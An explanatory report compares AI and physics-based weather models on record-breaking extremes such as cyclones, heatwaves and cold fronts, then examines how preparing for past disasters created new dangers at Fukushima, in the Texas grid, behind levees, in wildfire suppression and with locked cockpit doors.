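The networks did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. When trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, FourCastNet still forecast that Category 5 storms there would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific test storms, it did about as well as when trained on the full data. A similar test in the North Atlantic also showed partial success, but Atlantic storms made up only about 9% of the data removed in the global experiment, so many strong cyclones remained in the training data.

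In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai record rainfall, about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that the AI model GraphCast forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead, while another, Fuxi, predicted too little rain. They attribute GraphCast's success to translocation, meaning that it learned from similar storms in other regions, rather than to extrapolation beyond anything in its training data.

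A local record is therefore not necessarily out-of-distribution for a global model. In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time, but global training data contain many examples of 40°C. Most tests on record-breaking events use local records, so they measure a mixture of translocation and extrapolation. The cyclone experiment separates the two because it removed strong storms in every ocean from the training data.

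### A test on a whole year of records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on a much larger set of events. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Conditions in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands. With two readings a day, the heat records make up only about 0.09% of all cases, so they hardly affect a model's average score.

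Across all cases, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and both they and Pangu-Weather, another AI model, forecast wind more accurately. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018.

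The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which conditions broke the record. The models also forecast fewer records than occurred. HRES showed these biases much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data. This would fit the earlier finding that many neural networks extrapolate too flatly beyond their training data.

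The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it might seem.

### Why a perfect forecast falls short of the extremes that occur

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect forecast of the mean would have growing errors of this kind, because researchers select the cases by their outcome. Such errors therefore do not by themselves prove that a model has reached a limit.

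Suppose that a day's departure from normal temperature, Y, is the sum of a predictable part S and an unpredictable part N. Both follow the same bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 3°C, and they are independent. Since nobody can forecast N, the best forecast of the mean is S. Now take only the days that turned out to be 14°C above normal. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each contributed half, and the perfect forecast for those days averages only 7°C. In general, for bell curves,

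E[S | Y = y] = y × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N))

where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the previous record was 12°C above normal, days that break it by 2°C have an average forecast error of 7°C, and days that break it by 6°C have an error of 9°C. The forecast appears to have a ceiling although it has none. If we instead select the days on which the forecast was 7°C, the outcomes average exactly 7°C.

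The effect is smaller when the weather is more predictable. If the predictable part has nine times the variance of the unpredictable part, as it might a day or two ahead, the forecast predicts on average 90% of an extreme departure.

A forecast of the mean also predicts too few records. In the example with equal parts, the temperature goes more than 12°C above normal on about one day in 430, but the perfect forecast of the mean predicts this on only one day in 32,000. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore object to comparing HRES with AI models that minimise the squared error in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). Such models learn to forecast the mean, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, including an unpredictable part of its own. An ideal forecast of the kind HRES makes would predict records as often as they occur, though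 often on the wrong days.

The selection effect better explains the shortage of records in the AI forecasts than the greater accuracy of HRES. The unpredictable part of a single physics-based forecast is unrelated to the unpredictable part of the real weather. On days that turned out 14°C above normal, an ideal forecast of this kind would also average 7°C above normal, and its errors would vary more. The selection effect can explain why AI forecasts fall further short as the margin grows, but something else must explain why HRES fell short by less. Nor can the effect explain the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues tested every version of FourCastNet on the same storms.

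Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, by selecting cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This should have helped GraphCast. In the example above, the outcome averages 13°C when a perfect forecast of the mean is 13°C, but only 6.5°C when an ideal single forecast is 13°C. HRES was still more accurate, although the check used far fewer cases than the main test.

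### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by asking for a probability and scoring it on every day, whether or not a record occurred. The simplest such measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

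q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A score with this property is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose the true chance of a heat record is 10% every day. One forecaster always says 10% and another always says 50%. Over all days, the first has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.25, where lower is better. On record-breaking days alone, the second forecaster scores better, with 0.25 against 0.81, despite exaggerating the risk. An emergency manager who remembers only the disasters could easily prefer the second forecaster, and would then have to deal with many false alarms.

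The Brier score does not depend on how far a record is broken. To account for that margin, Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both used a threshold-weighted score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for exceeding every temperature above the old record. If the old record is 40°C, the score covers the forecast chances of exceeding 40.1°C, 40.2°C and so on. It remains proper because the researchers fix the threshold in advance.

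### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers have to compare forecasts with a reconstruction. One such reconstruction, ERA5, uses a single older version of ECMWF's model throughout, with a grid spacing of about 31 km. The alternative, HRES-fc0, is the starting state of each HRES forecast and comes from a newer version of the model with a spacing of about 9 km.

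ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about extremes. Using a coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 7,754 heat records for 2020 in ERA5 and 4,102 in HRES-fc0, with only 2,548 appearing in both. They compared both datasets with earlier records from ERA5, so some of the new "records" in HRES-fc0 reflect differences between the two models rather than unusual weather.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of comparing the AI models with ERA5, and HRES with HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared every model with both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors in two-day-ahead forecasts of the records that ERA5 shows for 2020.

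| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| Fuxi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is the least accurate against one reference and the most accurate against the other, even though the forecasts and selected events are the same. For wind, HRES has the lowest error against both.

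When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both models forecast a heat record, the ranking again depended on the reference. But the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather they used start from ERA5, so neither reference was neutral. Zhang and colleagues had also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to HRES-fc0, and compared both it and HRES with HRES-fc0. HRES was still more accurate on the records, even though the adjustment data included the test year, 2020, which should have helped GraphCast. The findings of the October studies do not account for this result. One possible reason is that HRES-fc0 and HRES come from the same physics-based model and may share some errors.

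### AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind

Newer AI systems produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with IFS-ENS on equal terms. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on the heat records of 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, with HRES-fc0 as the reference, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% lower than that of IFS-ENS.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. For London on 19 July 2022, all 50 physics-based forecasts were too cool, both 36 and 12 hours ahead.

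Much of this failure occurred because the ensemble was too narrow and too cool, which statistical adjustment can partly correct. Wessel and colleagues adjusted IFS-ENS using its errors from 2018 and 2019, as many weather services do in some form. This adjustment reduced the share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. It also lowered the Brier score by 14%, closing more than half of the gap with the AI ensembles on that measure.

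Wessel and colleagues also found that the ranking was less clear when they compared the forecasts with ERA5, where IFS-ENS was sometimes better. They therefore compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 7–10% lower than that of IFS-ENS three days ahead and 16–19% lower at three and a half days. The AI systems missed 50–52% of the records at the stations, and IFS-ENS missed 62–63%. This may be partly because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast covers a whole grid cell.

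Van Velthoven and colleagues also covered cold and wind. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) on data from 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, the ensembles' threshold-weighted scores for heat records were 18–34% lower than those of IFS-ENS two days ahead and 2–10% lower ten days ahead. For cold records, they were 34–41% lower two days ahead and 9–17% lower ten days ahead.

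For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over IFS-ENS grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far in standard deviations of each month's yearly maximum. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles' scores were 55–62% lower (better) two days ahead, but only 28 cases went that far, and some may belong to the same heatwave. IFS-ENS overstated the probability of such extreme heat about eightfold compared with how often it occurred, so the AI ensembles gained mainly by giving fewer false alarms. On a score covering the whole forecast distribution, WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than IFS-ENS in those 28 cases.

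Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is different from forecasting a disaster that happens. For extreme cold, the AI ensembles also forecast the events that occurred better than IFS-ENS did. When the cold was two standard deviations beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score on these events was about half that of IFS-ENS (lower is better).

Results for wind were mixed. Three of the four AI ensembles had scores 16–19% lower (better) than IFS-ENS for wind records two days ahead, but the small GenCast scored 29% higher. At ten days ahead, for winds far beyond the old records, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also did slightly worse than IFS-ENS, and only ArchesWeatherGen did better.

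The two October studies also have conflicting results for the physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. Wessel and colleagues tested it against HRES-fc0 and found that heat records occurred 48% more often than it had forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested it against ERA5 and found that it forecast the most extreme records far too often. The studies looked at different margins beyond the old record, but both covered the same year. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that some of the AI advantage may come from the difference between ERA5 and the climate of ECMWF's newer model.

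### Better tracks, weaker winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. It turns each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checks how much probability the map gives to the storm's actual position. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did better on 78%. In 2021–2023, GenCast did better than IFS-ENS on 68% of the storms, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model in the removal experiment, did better on 58%.

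WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate cyclones' peak winds in short- and medium-range forecasts, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. This may be partly because ERA5, on which both AI models were trained, also underestimates these winds. The developers later adjusted both models to HRES-fc0, but the strengths of the forecast storms remained closer to those in ERA5.

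Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether stronger winds went with lower pressure, as they should. The rank correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in HRES-fc0. This test is less demanding than one Sun and colleagues applied to FourCastNet, because a model can rank storms correctly by wind and pressure and still get the structure of each storm wrong. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's winds within about 200 km of a cyclone's centre did not balance the pressure forces as physics requires, even after training on the full data.

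These results are consistent with the removal experiment, since the training data of all three AI ensembles included strong cyclones. The study covered only storms that formed, so it could not count false alarms. AI ensembles also do not always forecast tracks better. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in TCBench, another comparison from 2026 with different models and storms, an American physics-based ensemble did better. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

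AI models also predicted the timing well but underestimated the intensity of the December 2022 cold front, part of Winter Storm Elliott. In parts of the US High Plains, the temperature fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in routine use, which moved it too slowly. However, the AI forecasts did not show how abrupt the change would be. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had simply learned the usual, faster speed of such fronts. Better timing alone would have been useful to ERCOT, since the front arrived early in Texas.

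### What remains in dispute

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in November 2026 and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Only a few of those studies dealt with such events, and almost all of these few tested AI models that give a single forecast. The review covered only journal articles, so it did not include the October comparisons of ensembles.

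Wessel and colleagues conclude that any weakness in extrapolating does not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. They do not claim that AI models can extrapolate. Sun and colleagues' experiment covers a more extreme situation, in which the training data contain no similar event anywhere, so both conclusions can be true. Researchers could test how the two findings are related by removing the worst heatwaves from an AI ensemble's training data and scoring the ensemble on every day of a later period. They would also need to remove similar heatwaves elsewhere, or the ensemble could learn from those.

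It is also unclear how far the heat results apply to other hazards and years. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, which gives researchers many cases to study. Heavy rain and the strongest winds are more local. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5 represents it poorly. Both October studies of records relied on a single year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble.

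Combining AI and physics-based models may reduce the need to choose between them. During the North China floods of July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at its edges, compared with three days when a conventional global model supplied them. Messori and colleagues found improvements from such combinations across many hazards, though combined forecasts can also get worse in unusual conditions. Developers might also add simulated extremes to the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports an AI generator that produced storms beyond the range in its training data.

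For now, which forecast is better depends partly on what it is used for. Messori and colleagues cite a study of temperature and wind extremes that compared HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model. HRES correctly predicted more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage, such as testing a hospital's backup generators before a storm. AIFS gave fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection is expensive, such as evacuating a city.

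## Which new dangers have come from preparing for past disasters?

Preparing for past disasters usually reduces harm, but it has also created new dangers. Backup systems designed around the same past event can fail together in a larger one. Levees encourage people to build houses on flood plains, and putting out small wildfires leaves more fuel for large ones. A barrier against one threat can also block rescue from another, as a locked cockpit door did in 2015.

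### Fukushima's design height

When engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, they had no record of past tsunami heights at the site, so they chose the 1960 tsunami from Chile as the event the plant had to withstand (its design basis). That tsunami had reached 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, this method was normal in Japan at the time. The designers also had no record of earthquakes just offshore, and they took this as support for the low figure.

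Evidence from elsewhere pointed to larger waves. A magnitude 9.5 earthquake had struck Chile in 1960 and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake had struck Alaska in 1964, both in geological settings similar to Japan's, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that such a large earthquake was possible off Japan. Engineers in other countries commonly added a safety margin by assuming that an earthquake stronger than any on record would strike as close to the site as possible. The IAEA found that the designers of Fukushima's first two reactors had not added this margin.

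TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, revised its estimates of tsunami height several times. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method, which relied on historical earthquakes and assumed that no earthquake in the part of the ocean trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. In 2009 TEPCO estimated a maximum height of 6.1 metres and raised the motors of some cooling pumps.

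TEPCO had also run trial calculations with a model that did not rely only on the local record, which a government research body had proposed in 2002. For a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, the model predicted a wave that would reach a height of about 15 metres on shore and flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator decided that the question needed more study. TEPCO took no precautions in the meantime, and the regulator did not demand any. The civil engineers were still reviewing the models in March 2011.

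The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0. The seawalls at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could hold back 5.5 metres, and they stopped the first tsunami wave, which was 4–5 metres high. The second came about ten minutes later and reached 14–15 metres. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators continued to supply power. Two others seem to have escaped the water, but their electrical panels were in a basement that flooded. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted.

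Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, so if one fails, another can take over. At Fukushima the layers shared a weakness, because the designers had not prepared any of them for such a large flood. The plant's thirteen generators offered little more protection than one would have, because the water reached nearly all of them. The plant withstood ground shaking well beyond its design values, with no sign of notable damage to its safety systems.

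### Why Onagawa survived

The Onagawa nuclear plant, about 120 km to the north, was the closest to the epicentre. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had initially expected a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on old documents and interviews. This was almost the same as TEPCO's initial estimate.

*Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), written by two Tohoku Electric engineers, describes how the company chose the height of the site. In 1968 the company set up a committee of nine outside and in-house specialists in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields. The committee pointed out that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher wave than the better-known tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. It concluded that ground about 15 metres high would be enough. The company already favoured roughly that height after comparing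 possible site levels, and it set the ground at 14.8 metres.

In 2011 the tide gauge at Onagawa recorded about 13 metres. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, so the site had less than a metre to spare. Some seawater entered a basement through a water channel, but the reactors shut down safely. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an IAEA team found the plant's structures "remarkably undamaged".

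The builders of the Fukushima plant cut the land from 35 metres above the sea to 10 metres to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater for cooling, according to NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*. The disadvantage of the lower ground appeared only in a tsunami larger than any in the plant's records.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for Onagawa. AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015) relays a Japanese newspaper story about a former vice president, Yanosuke Hirai, who fought a "one-man war" for a high seawall. As a boy, he had visited a shrine that the tsunami of 869 had destroyed. Sasagawa and Hirata credit the committee and describe a high site rather than a high wall. Hirai joined a planning committee in 1968, so both accounts may be partly right. The difference matters to anyone who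 wants to repeat the success, because a company can set up a committee but can't count on having someone like Hirai.

The Carnegie Endowment (2012) and the tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kanoğlu (2015) both called the Fukushima accident preventable. The survival of the Onagawa nuclear plant seems to support them, but one plant that survived by less than a metre is weak evidence of superior foresight. If the wave had been two metres higher, Onagawa might have failed too.

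Tohoku Electric's later estimates also depended on the local record. In the 1980s its staff looked for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai plain, which lies between the two plants. They found that the water had been 2.5–3 metres high there and had travelled about 3 km inland. They judged that the 1611 tsunami had been larger at Onagawa, and a simulation of it gave 9.1 metres. When the company applied the civil engineers' 2002 method, the estimate rose to 13.6 metres, very close to the actual height. The method worked at Onagawa because the record included large earthquakes nearby, but the estimate for Fukushima was based on the assumption that none would occur near that plant.

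TEPCO deserves more criticism for failing to take interim precautions than for failing to predict the 2011 tsunami. In 2009 the company had one estimate of 6.1 metres and another of about 15, and only later events showed which was closer. But even if the higher estimate had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, watertight rooms for the generators would have cost very little compared with the clean-up, which the Carnegie Endowment put at possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. High ground was also available, since the plant's offices stood on a cliff at 35 metres.

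### How Texas planned for the last freeze

In February 2011 cold weather disabled so many Texas power stations that ERCOT, the grid operator, had to cut off 4,000 MW of demand. ERCOT later used that winter's weather for the extreme case in its seasonal planning. For the extreme case in the winter of 2020–21, it assumed a peak demand of 67,208 MW, with about 14,000 MW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity out of action.

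ERCOT estimated that demand during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 would have reached 76,819 MW if it had not cut customers off. FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation of all kinds was unavailable for more than two days. At the worst point, ERCOT had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

| Case | Planned for | What happened |
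|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, tsunami height | 3.1 m at first, 6.1 m from 2009 | 14–15 m |
| Onagawa, tsunami height | Ground at 14.8 m | About 13 m, after the ground sank by 1 m |
| Texas, peak winter demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without cuts) |
| Texas, unavailable generation | About 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |

Demand exceeded the extreme case by about 9,600 MW, and lost generation exceeded it by about 20,000 MW. The error in expected supply was roughly twice the error in expected demand, as it was in the PJM area during Winter Storm Elliott.

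Texas had records of cold comparable to Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, whereas Fukushima's designers had no record of a comparable wave at their site. *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?* (Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much heating per person each historical cold spell would have required. On this measure, a storm in December 1989 was more severe than Uri, and those of 1951 and 1983 were nearly as severe. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had planned for a recent freeze rather than the worst one. The population had also grown, so the same cold would cause much more demand in 2021 than in 1989.

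Even if planners had correctly expected to lose 34,000 MW, the forecast alone would not have prevented the blackouts, because power stations would still have needed protection against the cold, such as insulated pipes. Federal investigators had recommended this protection after the 2011 freeze, but Texas left it largely to the owners until after Uri.

### The levee effect

In 1945 the geographer Gilbert White described how levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so a flood that gets past the levees does more damage. Researchers now call this the levee effect or the safe development paradox.

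Suppose a river floods 100 houses in one year out of ten, an average of 10 houses a year. A levee that is overtopped in only one year out of 100 reduces the average to one. If the safer land then attracts another 400 houses, the average rises to five. That is still half the original figure, but a flood that overtops the levee now reaches 500 houses instead of 100. The average exceeds the original 10 only if there are more than 1,000 houses.

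Levees can also change how people behave. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of four communities in north-eastern Italy. Residents rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statement that protective structures make people feel safe scored 4.49, and the statement that these structures eliminate the possibility of serious damage scored 3.92. People who believe the second statement have little reason to take precautions at home, such as moving the boiler out of the basement.

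Once a town has grown behind a levee, a higher levee becomes easier to justify because there is more to protect. The higher levee may then attract more building, until the town depends on expensive maintenance that it cannot safely stop. Raising levees in one place can also move the danger downstream, because water that can no longer spread over the land there flows on. In some places, landowners have competed to build higher levees than their neighbours.

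The Netherlands has some of the longest records of urban growth in flood-prone areas. The urban area that floods could reach grew sixfold during the 20th century. The share of urban land in flood-prone areas fell substantially after the catastrophic flood of 1953, then rose from about 27% to about 31% in recent decades, while the country built the Delta Works and other defences.

This timing fits the levee effect but does not prove it, since Dutch towns would have grown anyway. Di Baldassarre and colleagues argue that population and economic growth determine how much a country builds, while levees influence where. To measure this influence, researchers would need to know where people would have built the new houses without levees. Planners may also build a levee partly to allow growth. A port or city centre can be worth building on even if it floods once in several centuries, provided the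 planners expected the growth and the residents know about the remaining risk.

Protection does not always make people careless. Studies in Germany and France found that households in protected areas can take more precautions than those in unprotected areas. German households behind levees were also more likely to have flood insurance, but this was because of how the country's insurance system works. In the Netherlands, most people did not know how strong their levees were.

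The research covers some places and hazards much better than others. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022) reviewed 42 articles published between 2000 and 2021. Of these, 25 included cases in the United States, and 69% dealt only with river floods. The reviewers searched for articles that used "levee effect" or a similar term, so they would have missed studies of levees where nobody had noticed such an effect. Their review therefore cannot show how often levees have this effect.

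### A simulation of Europe's floods

In *The safe development paradox*, Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) estimated the size of the effect across the European Union using an agent-based model, which simulates many decision-makers responding to their own circumstances and to one another. In each region, a government compares costs and benefits to decide whether to raise its dikes. Governments do this only after a flood in one version of the model, and every six years in another.

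Households in the model decide whether to seal existing homes against water or to raise new ones. They overestimate the risk just after a flood and underestimate it after several years without one. People also move towards newly protected land, at rates based on data from Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000.

Haer and colleagues' main results are for a future with high greenhouse gas emissions. Average damage to homes in 2050 was about €10 billion a year if governments waited for floods and about €4.5 billion if they acted early. But when a flood overtopped the dikes, it caused more damage where governments had acted early, by an average of 4.4% for a 100-year flood and 8.6% for a 1,000-year flood. Around London, a 1,000-year flood caused about €22 million more damage per square kilometre.

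The extra damage from 1,000-year floods totalled €84 billion across all regions, although such floods would not strike all of Europe at once. That averages €84 million a year over 1,000 years, far less than the €5.5 billion a year that early action saves. The simulation therefore supports building dikes early, but it also shows that the rare floods that overtop them will do somewhat more damage. A government that looks only at average yearly damage would not notice this increase.

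The extra damage occurred mainly because households did less to protect themselves. On average across regions, 39% of residential areas had their own flood protection if governments waited and 36% if they acted early. In the quarter of regions with the least household protection, the share fell from 16% to 11%.

Haer and colleagues also tested two remedies. When governments acted early and required builders to elevate new homes, damage from extreme floods in the typical region fell back to within about 2% of its level under governments that waited. When households judged the risk correctly, damage in the typical region was 21% lower in a 100-year flood and 9% lower in a 1,000-year flood than under governments that waited. This second test assumed that tax reductions or insurance discounts would lead people to judge the risk correctly, so real incentives would probably achieve less.

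The population figures are another weak point because they come from one country with unusually strong flood defences. Haer and colleagues allowed for this by treating them as an upper limit and using a range of lower values, but the direction of the result is still easier to trust than its size.

### Wildfires that escape

Wildfire suppression can increase the hazard itself, whereas levees increase what a flood can destroy. Fires in mild weather burn dead wood and undergrowth, so putting them out leaves more fuel for later fires. In *Robustness and Fragility*, Carlson, who helped develop the theory of highly optimised tolerance, says that about a century of suppression by the US government has built up fuel in the country's forests. People have also built more homes at the forest edge. Carlson adds that many plants need fire for their seeds to germinate.

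In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) describe another effect, the suppression bias, which would occur even if no fuel built up. Crews can put out most fires that start in cool, calm weather, but they often fail in hot, dry wind. The fires that escape are therefore mostly those that burn in the worst conditions.

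Suppose that 90 out of 100 fires start in mild conditions and 10 in extreme ones, and that crews put out 98% of the mild fires and half of the extreme ones. About two mild fires and five extreme ones spread. Extreme fires are therefore 10% of all fires but about 70% of those that spread.

Kreider and colleagues simulated this effect separately from fuel build-up and climate change. Over a human lifespan, it changed wildfires more than either of the others alone. Escaped fires were more severe, and their ecological effects were less varied. The area burned also grew faster than expected from fuel build-up or climate change.

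These results come from a model and cover only the fires that remain, so they don't show whether suppression does more harm than good. In the example, crews halved the number of extreme fires that spread, leaving five. Suppression would increase the total damage only if the unburned fuel made those five much more destructive, or if people relied on the fire service and built more homes in the forest.

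Kreider and colleagues recommend letting more fires burn in mild and moderate conditions where this is safe. This policy is hard to follow near houses. A manager who lets a fire burn will probably be blamed if the wind changes, while nobody can trace a severe fire in 20 years' time to a fire that a crew put out today.

### The locked cockpit door

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. The designers had considered that a pilot might lose consciousness. On the Airbus A320, cabin crew could type in an emergency code to unlock the door after a short delay. During that delay, a pilot who suspected a hijacking could use a switch to keep the door locked and disable the keypad for several minutes.

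On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain tried to break the door down but could not. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The French investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2016 final report that the co-pilot, who had a serious mental illness, had crashed the plane deliberately. It noted that a door built to resist intruders had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time. It also found that the co-pilot had reason to fear losing his licence and his income if he reported his illness, and that German rules did not make clear when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public. The BEA recommended changes to medical supervision but not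 to the door.

A similar crash had already occurred in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out the co-pilot and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. The danger was on record 16 months before the Germanwings crash, but airlines had designed their procedures mainly around attackers outside the cockpit.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, as was already usual in the United States. A flight attendant would step in when one pilot went to the toilet. In 2016 the agency allowed airlines to decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule. They argued that it did not make flying safer and that the door stayed open longer while people changed places. The rule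 was meant to fix a danger created by the locked door, but it made an attack from the cabin, which the door was meant to prevent, slightly easier.

Nobody can count the hijackings that reinforced doors have prevented, so it is hard to say whether the doors have saved lives overall. The Germanwings and Mozambican crashes killed 183 people, while the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. If the doors have prevented even one attack on that scale, they have saved far more people than died in the two crashes.

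An ordinary door might not have saved those flights either. In 1999, before airlines fitted the reinforced doors, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic. US investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's actions at the controls, which Egypt disputes. The captain got back into the cockpit but could not save the plane.

### Comparing disasters in the same place

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often preparation goes wrong, as are blackout reports to how often forecasts fail. A fairer test would compare how the same places coped with one disaster and then another.

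*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts, from every inhabited continent. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers judged how four things had changed between them: the hazard, such as the amount of rain; the exposure, meaning the people and property in its path; the vulnerability, which includes poor preparation and weak emergency services; and the impact, such as deaths and financial losses.

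The team scored each change from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, and usually counted a change of more than about 50% as large. Because the scores involved judgement, several researchers checked each one, and specialists on the events reviewed them. They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with a random 80% of the pairs. The main pattern of correlations hardly changed, although the evidence for droughts was weaker.

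Vulnerability fell between the first and second events in 80% of the pairs. The second event had a smaller impact in 20 pairs and a larger one in 13. But in 18 of the 20 pairs with a smaller impact, the second event was no more severe than the first, so better preparation was not always the main reason for the reduction.

The results for more severe second events are more revealing.

| Second event compared with the first | Pairs | Impact larger | Impact unchanged | Impact smaller |
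|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more severe | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Much more severe | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The impact stayed the same or fell in six of the 11 pairs where the second event was somewhat more severe, but rose in six of the seven where it was much more severe. Kreibich and colleagues call these seven later events "unprecedented", meaning that local people had probably not experienced anything like them, not that the events broke records.

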